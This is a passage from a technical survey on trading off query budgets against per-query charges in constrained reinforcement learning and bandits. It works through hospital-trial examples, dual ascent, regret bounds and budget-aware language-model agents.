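Suppose the doctors in the trial with 1,000 patients and cure rates of 60% and 50% will accept either 200 evaluations or none. Without evaluations, the hospital picks a treatment by coin toss and expects 550 recoveries. With 200, it expects about 584. If its budget is 100 evaluations on average, it does best by requesting 200 in half of all trials, for an expected 567 recoveries. The slope of the value curve is 34/200, so the matching charge is 0.17 recoveries per evaluation.

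At that charge, the agent expects 550 recoveries after fees whether or not it buys the block, so never buying, always buying and every mixture of the two are optimal for it. Always buying uses twice the budget, while never buying stays within the budget but yields 17 fewer recoveries than the hospital could have had. Both policies have the same Lagrangian value as the best policy within the budget.

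*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states that every policy that solves the limited problem is also optimal at the matching charge, but the reverse need not hold. In its example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a region between them. The only weights that make the right policy optimal also make every other policy optimal, so the agent cannot use them to choose a policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the idea that the right multiplier is sufficient "seriously flawed" for the same reason. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, and standard methods may well return it even when only a randomised policy makes the best use of the budget.

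This difficulty doesn't arise with W(B) = 20√B, because the slope changes at every point. At a charge of 2, every optimal policy averages exactly 25 queries. But a problem with finitely many states and actions has a value curve made of straight segments, and all the budgets along a segment match the same charge. A smooth curve can only approximate such a value curve, though the approximation may be very close if the segments are short.

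The agent at least needs only a simple mixture. Beutler and Ross proved that, for long-run averages, the best policy under one limit is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limit. According to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, an agent with K such limits never needs to randomise in more than K states. With a single query budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. After finding the charge, the hospital still has to find the probabilities to use in that state.

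## Where the correspondence fails, and how a charge can be adjusted to meet a budget

Suppose a hospital has a standard treatment that cures 70% of patients and a new one that cures either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. Before treating its 1,000 patients, it can give the new treatment to a few others in a pilot and pay doctors to evaluate them. It orders these evaluations as a single batch, so it can't stop early or add more later. To keep the sums simple, recoveries in the pilot don't count.

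Without a pilot, the new treatment's expected cure rate is 50%, so the hospital uses the standard one. It should switch only if the pilot raises that expected rate above 70%, which requires a probability of more than 5/6 that the new treatment is the good version. One evaluation can't do this, because a single recovery raises the probability only from 1/2 to 4/5 and the expected cure rate to 68%.

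Two recoveries out of two raise the probability to 16/17, and the hospital switches. If the new treatment is good, this happens 64% of the time and gains 100 recoveries. If it is bad, this happens 4% of the time and loses 500. The expected gain is therefore

½ × 0.64 × 100 − ½ × 0.04 × 500 = 22 recoveries.

The hospital switches if recoveries outnumber failures by at least two, whatever the batch size. It therefore switches after a batch of three only if all three patients recover, and after a batch of four if at least three do.

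| Evaluations in the batch | Recoveries needed to switch | Expected gain W | Added by the last evaluation | Gain per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | Never switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 23.6 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 |

### Budgets that no charge selects

If the hospital is charged c recoveries per evaluation, it orders none when c is above 11, two when c is between about 6.1 and 11, and four when c is between about 3.3 and 6.1. Whatever the charge, it never orders just one, because one evaluation gains nothing. It never orders three either. At a charge of 7, for example, three evaluations leave a net gain of 2.6, while two leave 8. At a charge of 5, three leave 8.6, while four leave 14.2.

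At a charge of exactly 11, ordering two evaluations and ordering none both leave a net gain of zero. If the hospital tosses a coin between them, it meets an expected budget of one evaluation and gains 11 recoveries on average, whereas under a hard budget of one it gains none. The example is consistent with the zero-duality-gap theorem, which assumes that the agent can randomise. Without randomisation, the duality gap is 11 recoveries at a budget of one. At a budget of three it is about 4.5, since tossing a coin between two evaluations and four gains 28.1 recoveries on average.

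Such irregular gains are common when choosing the best of several options. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, found that with many identical options it is often better to ignore some than to spread the measurements evenly. If the hospital had two new treatments like the one above and two evaluations, it would gain 22 recoveries by using both on one treatment and nothing by using one on each. They also showed, for several classes of problem, that the value of measurements becomes concave once each option has been measured enough. The pilot's gains are less regular because each evaluation has only two possible results. A fifth evaluation adds about 1.0 recoveries and a sixth about 5.6.

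*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes a practical remedy for laboratories where the first repeat of an experiment is worth less than the second. For each experiment, the laboratory finds the number of repeats with the highest average value per repeat, then runs the experiment with the best average. In the pilot, the best average is 11, from a batch of two. That average is also the highest charge at which the hospital would order any evaluations.

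In a related result from economics, Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how one measures information. If the measure is how far the evidence is expected to move the belief, a small amount of information can be a small chance of a decisive experiment. The value of well-chosen information is then concave, and its first unit is always worth something. The proof averages two experiments, much as the hospital's coin averages two batches. A hospital can't do this if it counts whole evaluations and won't toss coins.

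### Stopping after a failure

Suppose the doctors now report each result before the hospital orders the next evaluation, and the hospital has planned for two. If the first patient doesn't recover, a second evaluation can't make the hospital switch, so it stops. The first patient has a one-half probability of recovering, so the plan averages 1.5 evaluations and still gains 22 recoveries.

This plan meets an expected budget of 1.5 but needs a hard budget of two, because half of the pilots use two evaluations. If the hospital follows the plan with probability two-thirds and otherwise runs no pilot, it averages one evaluation and gains 14.7 recoveries, compared with 11 when it had to order a batch. Reporting results one at a time does not help a hospital with a hard budget of one.

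A health service that can pay for 1,000 evaluations across 1,000 similar pilots can make use of the average, but a clinic with one pilot and one appointment with the doctor can't. (Regret bounds address how far apart the two kinds of budget can be in the worst case.)

### Why finding the right charge isn't enough

The matching charge doesn't determine the probabilities the agent should use when it randomises, as the earlier choice between 200 evaluations and none showed. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which the correct probability changes while the multiplier stays the same. The example has two states, left and right, and in its simplest version only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right. Moving earns 1 unit of reward but lowers a second score by 1, and the expected second score must not be negative. An agent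 that starts on the right gets 1 unit of reward and a second score of 1.

Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moves, its second score averages −0.6, which breaks the limit. If it never moves, it meets the limit but its reward averages only 0.2. The best policy is to move with probability one quarter, which brings the average second score to exactly zero and the average reward to 0.4.

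The matching multiplier is 1, at which the penalty cancels the reward for moving, so every policy has the same total of 0.4. If the agent started on the left 60% of the time, the multiplier would still be 1, but the agent should move with probability two-thirds.

The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected result against an opponent who plays at random, but an opponent who adapts can exploit any strategy other than random play. Similarly, the agent needs a policy that remains best when the multiplier can change in response.

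Changing the weights doesn't help either. In the task where an agent has to spend a third of its time in each of two regions, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that raising one region's weight above 1 and above the other's makes the agent stay in that region permanently. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the region between the two, which leaves too little time for them.

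Ruling out randomisation also makes the problem computationally harder. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding the best deterministic policy under even one limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. When policies may randomise and the limits apply to averages, linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time.

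### A price that depends on what is left

For a hard budget, the remedy is to include the number of remaining queries in the agent's state. Let V(b, t) be the highest task reward the agent can expect from t further rounds if it has b queries left. (It also depends on the agent's belief, which the notation leaves out.) If the agent queries now, it continues with b − 1 queries instead of b. A query is therefore worthwhile only if the answer is worth more than

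price = V(b, t) − V(b − 1, t).

This price is an opportunity cost, the reward the agent gives up by not having the query later. Grocery delivery companies face the same calculation when they accept an order, because each order uses delivery capacity that a later customer might need. *A Concave Value Function Extension for the Dynamic Programming Approach* (2019) defines the opportunity cost of an order as the company's expected future profit without the order minus its expected future profit with it.

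To see how the charge changes, suppose that a doctor can carry out two evaluations over four weeks. A new clinical question arises each week, and one evaluation would settle it. Half of these questions are important, and settling each of those is worth 10 recoveries, while settling each of the others is worth 2. The hospital learns which kind of question it faces before deciding whether to ask the doctor.

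In the final week, a leftover evaluation has no later use, so its price is zero. With one week to follow and one evaluation left, the price is 6, the average value of next week's question. With two weeks to follow, the hospital would use the evaluation next week if the question was important and otherwise save it for the last week, so the price is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. Working backwards in this way gives the other prices.

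| Weeks still to follow | Price with one evaluation left | Price with two left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |

The charge rises as the hospital uses up evaluations and falls as the weeks run out. Under the best plan, the hospital always evaluates an important question if it has any evaluations left, and evaluates a minor one only if it has as many evaluations left as weeks, counting the current week. This plan gains 17 recoveries on average.

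A fixed charge of 5 recoveries can't reproduce this behaviour. A hospital facing that charge would evaluate every important question, which averages two evaluations over four weeks and gains 20 recoveries. That satisfies an expected budget of two, but nearly a third of four-week periods would need three or four evaluations. If the hospital kept the charge but stopped after two evaluations, it would gain 16.25. The missing 0.75 is lost because the hospital would still reject minor questions at the end, leaving some evaluations unused.

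McMahan writes the general calculation as a dynamic programme, which works backwards from the last step. The state includes the amount spent so far, and the agent may choose only actions that keep the total within the limit. With a query budget of 200, tracking the amount spent multiplies the number of states by at most 201. The resulting problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so it has a deterministic optimal policy and the hospital doesn't need to randomise. The agent's belief is still the part of the state that takes the most computation.

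An expected budget needs a different method, because the agent can't tell from what it spent in one run how much it would have spent if events had gone differently. McMahan has the agent assign a budget to each possible next state, so that the average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, fits within what is left. In the pilot that stops after a failure, the hospital starts with a budget of 1.5 and spends one on the first evaluation. It then assigns a budget of one to recovery and zero to failure, which each have a probability of one half, so the average is the remaining 0.5. Choosing these budgets can be very hard when there are many possible next states. McMahan's algorithm makes it manageable by rounding the costs and allowing the policy to exceed the limit slightly.

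### Raising and lowering the charge

Often nobody knows the value curve, so nobody can calculate the right charge beforehand. A common solution is to start with a guess, observe how many queries the agent makes, and correct the charge. If N is the average number of queries at the present charge and B is the target, then

new c = the larger of 0 and c + η × (N − B).

The step size η is a small positive number that controls how much the charge changes at each update. The charge rises when the agent asks too often and falls when it asks too seldom. It stops changing only if N equals B, or if c is zero and N is below B, which is again the complementary slackness condition.

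The rule comes from the upper bound that each charge c gives on W(B). Raising c slightly lowers the charged agent's net return at a rate of N and raises the constant cB at a rate of B. The bound therefore changes at a rate of B − N, and the rule moves c in the direction that lowers the bound. Many papers call the method dual ascent because they write the problem as a minimisation, where the same steps raise a lower bound.

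The rule needs only a count of queries, so the agent can correct the charge without knowing how much reward it has earned. This is convenient when most rewards are hidden.

With the value curve 20√B, an agent charged c per query makes 100/c² queries. Suppose the target is 25 queries, the step size is 0.01 and the first charge is 1. The agent makes 100 queries, so the charge rises to 1.75. It then makes about 33, so the charge rises to 1.83, and further corrections bring it closer to the correct value of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the first correction raises the charge to 8.5, at which the agent makes fewer than two queries, and the charge later swings around 2 without settling.

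A smaller step doesn't stop every oscillation. Suppose a health service runs a long series of the batch pilots described above, with a target of one evaluation per pilot and a step size of 1. At a charge of 10.5, the next pilot uses two evaluations, so the charge rises to 11.5. The following pilot uses none, so the charge falls back to 10.5. With a smaller step the charge would move less, but the pilots would still alternate between two evaluations and none. They average one evaluation and a gain of 11 recoveries per pilot, the same as if a coin toss decided between two evaluations and none each time.

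Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this oscillation. They train a policy that takes the multiplier as part of its state, so it learns the best response to any value, and they keep updating the multiplier while the agent is working. In their three-region example, the agent switches between always staying in a region and always leaving it. Neither policy is correct on its own, but the agent spends exactly a third of its time in the region on average. They prove that if some policy stays strictly within the limits, this method meets those limits in the long run with probability one. The average reward per step falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η.

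They also explain why the multiplier works as a memory. If the charge starts at zero and the floor at zero never comes into play, then at any time

c = η × (queries made so far − queries allowed so far).

In the series of pilots, the health service must therefore exceed its allowance by 110 evaluations before the charge can climb from zero to 11 with a step size of 0.1. A smaller step brings the final average closer to the best possible but lets the service exceed its allowance by more at the start. The service could avoid most of this excess by setting the initial charge to a good guess. A long-run guarantee is of little use for a single short trial.

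Because the policy keeps switching, an engineer can't stop the process and keep whichever policy is in use. Saving all the policies and picking one at random gives the right average behaviour, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call storing the whole sequence impractical when each policy is a neural network. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour.

Many systems save time by improving the policy only slightly after each change in the multiplier, which delays the policy's response. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested such a method over 400,000 short runs, the multiplier passed its switching point at around run 382,000, but the policy didn't change until around run 390,000. Meanwhile, the multiplier kept rising, and the temporary violations were larger than with the policy they had trained in advance.

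The relative speeds of the two updates may matter too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulated a choice between two actions in which the agent had to take the worse one at least half the time. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the probability of the worse action swung between zero and one. When the policy changed more slowly, the probability settled at one half after some oscillation. According to the post, nearly all papers that separate the speeds make the multiplier the slow one. The post argues for the reverse, but supports it only with an outline of an argument and this small simulation, and acknowledges that a full analysis is missing.

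### Stated budgets in working systems

Three systems from 2019 to 2026 show how well an adjusted charge can meet a budget in practice. The scarce resource is medical tests and other measurements, calls to a robot's neural network, or a language model's steps, rather than expert reward queries, but the equations are nearly the same.

*Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2019) studies programs that buy measurements one at a time before classifying a case, as a doctor orders tests before making a diagnosis. In earlier work, the user had to choose a multiplier and find out after training how much the program would spend. The 2019 method lets the user set an average budget per case and adjusts the multiplier during training to meet it.

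Their program learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, so its policies were deterministic and could oscillate around the target. They proposed stopping training when this oscillation appeared and keeping the best version that stayed within the budget. On a dataset with 50 measurements per case and a target of 10, the multiplier and the spending swung widely at first, then approached stable values. Even with larger budgets, the program never took more than about 35 measurements, because more didn't improve its accuracy.

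For a hard budget, Janisch and colleagues removed the charge and made any unaffordable measurement unavailable, so the program never overspent. Its state included which measurements it had already taken, which implied how much budget was left. On the dataset with 50 measurements, it was less accurate than the version with an average budget, which could spend more on difficult cases and less on easy ones. On a diabetes dataset, the hard budget did better over a range of costs. Janisch and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the average-budget version, so the result probably isn't evidence that a hard limit is better in itself.

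*TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) applies both a fixed charge and an adjusted one to robots. Most robots consult their control policy at a fixed rate, such as 50 times a second, even when standing still. In TARC, each consultation returns an action and the length of time to hold it. The fixed-charge version subtracts c for each consultation. The other version uses the rule above to adjust c to meet a target. This target is an expected budget, because it limits only the expected number of consultations, although the paper calls it a hard constraint.

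In simulation, a four-legged robot had targets of 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the full consultation rate. Adjusting the charge brought its consultation rate within 5% of the target on average. At 60% and 70%, the robot performed about as well as one that consulted its policy at every step, but it performed worse at 30% and 40%.

A fixed charge was a much harder way to control the rate at which a robot consulted its policy. For the four-legged robot, charges up to 0.001 made no difference to the rate. Between 0.001 and 0.005 the rate dropped sharply without harming performance, and from 0.05 upwards performance collapsed. For a small radio-controlled car, the rate hardly changed over the range of charges that Sukhija and colleagues tried, so an engineer could not have used those charges to set it.

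A fixed charge can still greatly reduce queries when their exact number doesn't matter. With a charge of 0.005, the physical four-legged robot consulted its policy 365 times per 1,000 steps, a reduction of 64%, and performed slightly better than the robot that consulted it at every step. In a simulated task where a large model controlled a robot arm, a fixed charge reduced calls to the model by about 38% without reducing success.

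### One agent, many budgets

TARC trains a separate policy for each target. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language models to work with whatever budget a user states. The models completed tasks in simulated apps and a simple grid world, with limits on steps, app calls or tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). Each resource in each environment had its own policy. Every turn, the prompt included the total budget and the amount remaining, so the remaining budget was part of the model's state.

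Two of the paper's eleven training objectives learn how much to charge. Each training budget has its own charge, because with a single limit on the average, a model could overspend on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. The simpler objective, Rate, subtracts the charge once if an attempt goes over budget, rather than at every step. The charge for a budget rises when more than a permitted share of attempts overspend and falls when fewer do. This limits how often the model goes over budget, which a limit on the average number of steps can't do.

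Rate has a weakness early in training. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same task and budget, so if every attempt exceeds the budget, they all receive the same penalty and it cancels out. If they all fail the task as well, the model learns nothing. A second objective, Dual, adds a penalty that grows with the amount of overspending, so an attempt that slightly exceeds the budget scores better than one that far exceeds it.

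Lamb and colleagues measured how often each trained model solved a task within its budget, then calculated how far this rate fell below the best rate any objective achieved at that budget. The table gives the average shortfall over eight experiments for five of the objectives.

| Objective | Treatment of attempts that go over budget | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned price, plus a penalty for the amount | 2.92 |
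| Gate | No reward | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | Reward of −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Learned price only | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Stopped at the limit during training | 7.56 |

Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so the small difference between Dual and Gate may well be due to chance. The result for Gate suggests that a learned charge isn't essential, since withholding the reward from attempts that exceeded the budget worked almost as well. Gate also did better than stopping each attempt at the limit, even though both reward only success within the budget. Under Gate, the model continues past the limit during training, so the training method can discourage the actions that took it there.

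The trained models changed their behaviour to suit the budget. With a limit of 10 steps, the larger model made up to about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32 steps. A version trained on task success alone made about one call per step whatever the budget. The improvements mostly carried over to budgets not seen in training.

No objective kept the models within every budget. Lamb and colleagues capped the prices so that a successful attempt that overspent never scored below a failed attempt that stayed within budget. Once a price reaches its cap, the model can keep exceeding that budget more often than permitted. They conclude that a strict limit still needs a cutoff when the model is in use.

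## What regret bounds show about charges and budgets

The earlier examples derived the matching charge from a known value curve. Without one, a hospital can use regret bounds, which hold whatever the cure rates are. An upper bound limits how much a particular method can lose, while a lower bound shows that every method loses at least a certain amount on some problem. If the two grow in the same way with the horizon, the budget or the charge, they establish the worst-case rate, which is how fast the loss grows, ignoring constant factors.

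### The hardest gap for a given budget

The hospital described earlier uses 200 evaluations to compare two treatments, then gives the other 800 patients whichever did better. Its expected loss on those 800 depends on the true gap between the cure rates. The figures below assume that the two rates lie on either side of 50%.

| True gap (percentage points) | Chance of picking the worse treatment | Expected recoveries lost among 800 patients |
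|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 24% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 8% | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.3 |

The worst case is a gap of about five points, a little less than the standard error of the measured difference, because a large gap is easy to detect and a tiny one hardly matters. In the worst case, the hospital loses about 0.17/√B recoveries per remaining patient, where B is the number of evaluations. Four times as many evaluations would therefore halve the loss on 800 patients, along with the standard error and the worst-case gap.

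With A arms instead of two, each arm gets about B/A queries, so the hardest gap is proportional to √(A/B). The agent loses a fixed fraction of that gap in every round, which adds up to something of order T√(A/B). Efroni and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate. For rewards between 0 and 1 and at least two arms, every method with a budget of B faces some problem on which

expected regret ≥ (1/140) × the smaller of T√(A/B) and T.

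The constant is far too small to be useful to a hospital. With two treatments, 1,000 patients and 200 evaluations, the formula guarantees a loss of at least 0.7 recoveries, while the simple plan above can lose nearly ten. The formula does show how the bound grows as the agent queries less often. Querying one round in a hundred instead of every round makes the bound ten times as high.

A simple method achieves the same rate. The agent runs a good ordinary bandit algorithm for B rounds and queries every reward. Its regret over those rounds is of order √(AB), or √(A/B) per round. Once the budget is gone, the agent picks one of those B rounds at random in each remaining round and repeats the action it took there. Its average regret per round therefore stays the same for the rest of the run.

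This method never exceeds its budget, but the lower bound also covers methods that keep to B queries only on average. Replacing a hard budget with an expected one therefore can't improve the worst-case rate. It can still help by a constant factor, and when the budget is very small it can allow some gain where a hard budget allows none, as in the batch pilot. The theorem requires the average to stay within B on every possible problem. An agent that only has to meet its budget on average over its belief, as in the Lagrangian analysis, has more freedom because it can make more than B queries when the treatments turn out to be hard to compare and fewer when they are easy.

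If the budget arrives gradually, the regret rate becomes the sum of √(A/B(t)) over all rounds, where B(t) is the total released by round t. If it arrives evenly, this sum is only about twice what it would be with the whole budget available at the start.

### Why a charge leads to a two-thirds power

When queries are free, a bandit's worst-case regret over T rounds grows as √T. Tucker and colleagues proved that with a charge of c per query, regret plus total query charges grows at least as fast as c^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and that some algorithms achieve this rate. If a hospital treats 1,000 times as many patients, √T rises about 32-fold and T^(2/3) rises 100-fold.

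The reason is again that one size of gap is hardest for the agent. To tell apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² queries, for a total charge of about c/Δ². If it guesses instead, it may lose TΔ in reward. The two amounts both equal c^(1/3)T^(2/3) when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3). This gap is the hardest because larger gaps take fewer queries to detect and smaller ones lose less reward if the agent guesses wrong. For a health service with 100,000 patients and a charge of 0.1 recoveries per query, the hardest gap is about one percentage point, and both amounts are about 1,000 recoveries, ignoring constants.

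The proof makes this precise with K coins, where heads earns a reward of 1. The agent has to find the one coin that comes up heads with probability (1 + ε)/2, while the others are fair. The argument has four steps.

1. Imagine first that every coin is fair. The agent has only T plays to share among K coins, so it can't play all of them often. If we pick a coin at random, there is at least a one-third chance that the agent plays it no more than 6T/K times.
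2. Now bias the coin we picked. An agent that makes n queries can barely tell the difference if n is small, because n observed tosses change the probability of any event by at most ε√n. The agent therefore still neglects the biased coin with a probability of at least 1/3 − ε√n.
3. Neglecting it costs ε/2 in each of at least T(1 − 6/K) rounds. Adding the charges gives

cost-inclusive regret ≥ (Tε/2) × (1 − 6/K) × (1/3 − ε√n) + cn.

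4. Set ε to the hardest gap, (c/T)^(1/3). If n is much smaller than (T/c)^(2/3), the first term is of order c^(1/3)T^(2/3). If n is about that large, the charges alone are of that order.

With many coins, even the best choice of n leaves a total of about 0.1 × c^(1/3)T^(2/3). The argument needs more than six coins, so it doesn't cover a trial of two treatments, but the budget result can cover that case.

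### Deriving one rate from the other

Suppose that some method loses at most aT/√B in reward when it makes B queries, where a is a constant that depends on the problem. An agent that pays c per query can use the same method, and its cost-inclusive regret is then at most

cB + aT/√B.

The first term rises with B and the second falls. The derivative, c − aT/(2B^(3/2)), is zero at

B* = (aT/2c)^(2/3).

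At this point aT/√B* equals 2cB*, so the total is

3cB* = 3 × (a/2)^(2/3) × c^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

This is the rate when each query carries a charge. Query charges make up one third of the total and lost reward makes up two thirds, whatever the values of a, c and T. Tucker and colleagues use the same calculation to decide in advance how many queries one of their methods should make.

For the health service with 100,000 patients, two treatments and a charge of 0.1 recoveries, a is about 0.17 and B* is about 1,930.

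| Evaluations B | Charges cB | Reward lost in the hardest case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 760 | 810 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 538 | 638 |
| 1,930 | 193 | 387 | 580 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 269 | 669 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 190 | 990 |

The table leaves out the loss among the evaluated patients, which is under 20 recoveries at B*. The total changes slowly near its minimum. Making B*/2 queries raises it by 11%, and making 2B* raises it by 14%, so a rough guess at a or T does little harm.

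The lower bound also carries over, but is weaker by a factor of two. For any agent that pays per query, let N be the largest average number of queries it makes on any problem. On that problem it pays cN. By Efroni and colleagues' theorem, there is also a problem on which it loses at least T√(A/N)/140 in reward. Its worst-case total is at least the larger of these amounts, so it is at least half their sum. Minimising the sum over N again gives (cA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to a constant, and this argument works for two arms.

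The formula fails for extreme charges. If c is so small that B* exceeds T, the agent should query every round, and the total is of order √T plus the charges. If c is so large that B* falls below the number of arms, B* queries are too few to cover every arm, and the agent's loss may be proportional to T.

### The price that a budget implies

Reading the formula backwards gives the charge at which a given budget would be the best choice:

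c = aT/(2B^(3/2)).

This is the slope of the bound, just as the shadow price is the slope of the value curve. The implied price falls with the budget to the power of 3/2, so a budget four times as large implies a price one eighth as high. For the trial with 1,000 patients and 200 evaluations, the implied price is about 0.03 recoveries per evaluation. A hospital that values a recovery at £50,000 would be valuing an evaluation at £1,500, which is well below the doctors' fee of £5,000, so by this measure its budget is too large.

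However, these formulas relate one bound to another and don't describe what an agent does, or should do, on a particular problem. The hardest gap shrinks as B grows, so each point on the curve aT/√B comes from a different problem, whereas the health service faces only one.

If the health service's two treatments differ by ten points, about 850 evaluations minimise the total, at about 103 recoveries. After 1,930 evaluations, another is worth less than 0.001 recoveries, although the implied price is 0.1. If the treatments differ by only a tenth of a point, choosing by coin toss loses 50 recoveries on average, so giving up 193 to investigate is a waste. The figure of 1,930 is a sensible precaution for someone who knows nothing about the gap and must fix the number in advance. An agent that can react to its results should usually stop earlier or later.

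### The same pair of rates in other problems

Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, analysed both a limit on advice and a charge for observations, without assuming that rewards come from fixed distributions. In their first problem, the agent consults M of N advisers in each round, and its regret over T rounds is of order √((N/M) × T × ln N). The agent makes B = MT consultations in total, so the order becomes T√(N ln N/B), which has the familiar T/√B form.

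In their second problem, the agent may observe the rewards of any arms it likes, including ones it didn't play, for c each. The regret, with charges included, is of order

(cN ln N)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √(T ln N).

Putting a = √(N ln N) into the formula for 3cB* gives the first term. The second term is larger when observations are almost free. Seldin and colleagues also proved lower bounds that match both results apart from logarithmic factors.

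The same pattern appears when queries are free but switching actions is charged or capped. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) studies agents that either incur a charge of c each time they change action or may change at most S times. A factory that has to rebuild its assembly line for each new schedule faces this problem. For a bandit with n arms, the regret rates are T√(n/S) with the cap and (cn)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) with the charge, up to logarithmic factors.

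They recovered the upper bound for the charge by minimising over S, as above. They also used the same relation in reverse to prove a lower bound for the limit. Let R be the best worst-case regret with S switches, and set the charge per switch, c, to R/(2S). If an agent facing this charge uses the best method for the limit, it loses at most R in reward and R/2 in charges. The total, 1.5R, can't be below the lower bound other researchers had already proved for charges. Substituting R/(2S) for c in that bound and solving for R gives a lower bound on R of order T√(n/S).

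Converting a method is harder than converting a bound. An agent designed for a charge has a guarantee only on its average number of switches, so a single run may exceed a hard limit. A bandit agent can easily avoid this by dividing the run into S blocks and keeping to one arm throughout each block, so that it switches at most S − 1 times.

No such easy method existed for the setting where the agent sees every action's result after each round. The existing algorithms made few switches on average, but none had been shown to stay near that average with high probability, and some could far exceed it. Altschuler and Talwar designed algorithms whose number of switches is reliably close to the average, then made them stay with their current action if they ever reached the limit. This change increases regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

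That version of the problem also shows that the two-thirds power isn't universal. When S is small, regret falls as (T log n)/S, without a square root. Minimising cS plus this regret gives a total of order √(cT log n), split equally between charges and lost reward. The power of T and the split both depend on how quickly the loss falls as the agent uses more of the scarce resource, B. If the loss falls as 1/B^p, charges make up p/(1 + p) of the minimum total.

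A charge on one resource can also make more of another resource useless beyond some point. Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, gave the agent a budget of B observations and charged it one unit of reward for every switch. If the agent can observe only the arm it plays, its regret falls as T√(K/B) until B reaches about K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where K is the number of arms. After that, more observations don't improve the rate. In the hardest problems, observing the arm in play is useful only just after a switch, so more observations don't help when the charge rules out more switches. The plateau disappears if the agent may also observe arms it isn't playing.

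### Different patients, different fees

The bounds so far treat all rounds as alike, but patients differ, and so do the prompts that users send to a language model. Baudry and colleagues describe each case by d features and assume that the average reward of each of K arms is a weighted sum of those features. With a charge of c for each arm observed, their methods have a worst-case regret of order (cKd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

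Wei and colleagues study budgets in a similar setting, where an agent chooses between language models. If the agent evaluates the answers of all K models on m prompts, its regret must be at least of order T√(d/m). At c per answer, the evaluations cost cKm. Choosing m to minimise the sum of this regret bound and the evaluation cost gives (cKd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), the same rate that Baudry and colleagues found. This checks the scaling but doesn't prove it, because the two papers make different assumptions about how rewards can change over time. Wei and colleagues' upper bound for their own method is also higher than their lower bound by a factor of √d.

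Fees differ too. A short factual answer is cheap to check, while a legal argument may take an expert hours. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, let each action have its own query cost and also let the rewards of similar actions be related. They start from the information gain of a set of actions, which measures how much uncertainty about the rewards T well-chosen observations of those actions can remove. The cost-adjusted information gain, written Γ, is then

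Γ = ∫ (information gain of all actions that cost at least v) dv,

where v runs from zero to the highest cost. Suppose that some actions cost 0.1 to query and the others cost 5. Then Γ is 0.1 times the information gain of all the actions, plus 4.9 times that of the expensive ones. The cost-inclusive regret of their main method is of order Γ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so Γ takes the place of c.

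If the actions are unrelated, Γ is at most the sum of their costs times a logarithm. If nine treatments cost 0.1 each to evaluate and a tenth costs 5, the sum is 5.9. Applying the highest cost to all ten would give 50 instead, which makes the bound about twice as high after taking the cube root. The weighted budgets of Efroni and colleagues give the same dependence on the sum of costs. Their lower bound for a budget of B in total costs is T√(sum of costs/B), apart from a logarithm. Adding B to this bound and minimising over B gives the cube root of the sum times T^(2/3).

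Γ is much smaller than the sum if the expensive actions resemble one another, such as ten doses of one drug, or if their rewards are almost certain beforehand. It doesn't account for what cheap queries reveal about expensive actions. Schur and colleagues proved that their rate is the best possible for unrelated actions, up to logarithmic factors, but left the question open for related actions, where such indirect learning could help. Indirect learning seemed to matter a great deal in their simulations. When they raised the highest query cost, their method's total hardly changed, while the totals of two older methods rose.

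They also say their result improves how regret depends on the number of arms, from a power of 2/3 in Tucker and colleagues' work to 1/3. This seems to overstate the difference, because the older method that fixes its number of queries in advance has a bound proportional to a^(2/3). For a good bandit algorithm, a is about the square root of the number of arms, which already gives a power of 1/3.

### When the problem is easier than the worst case

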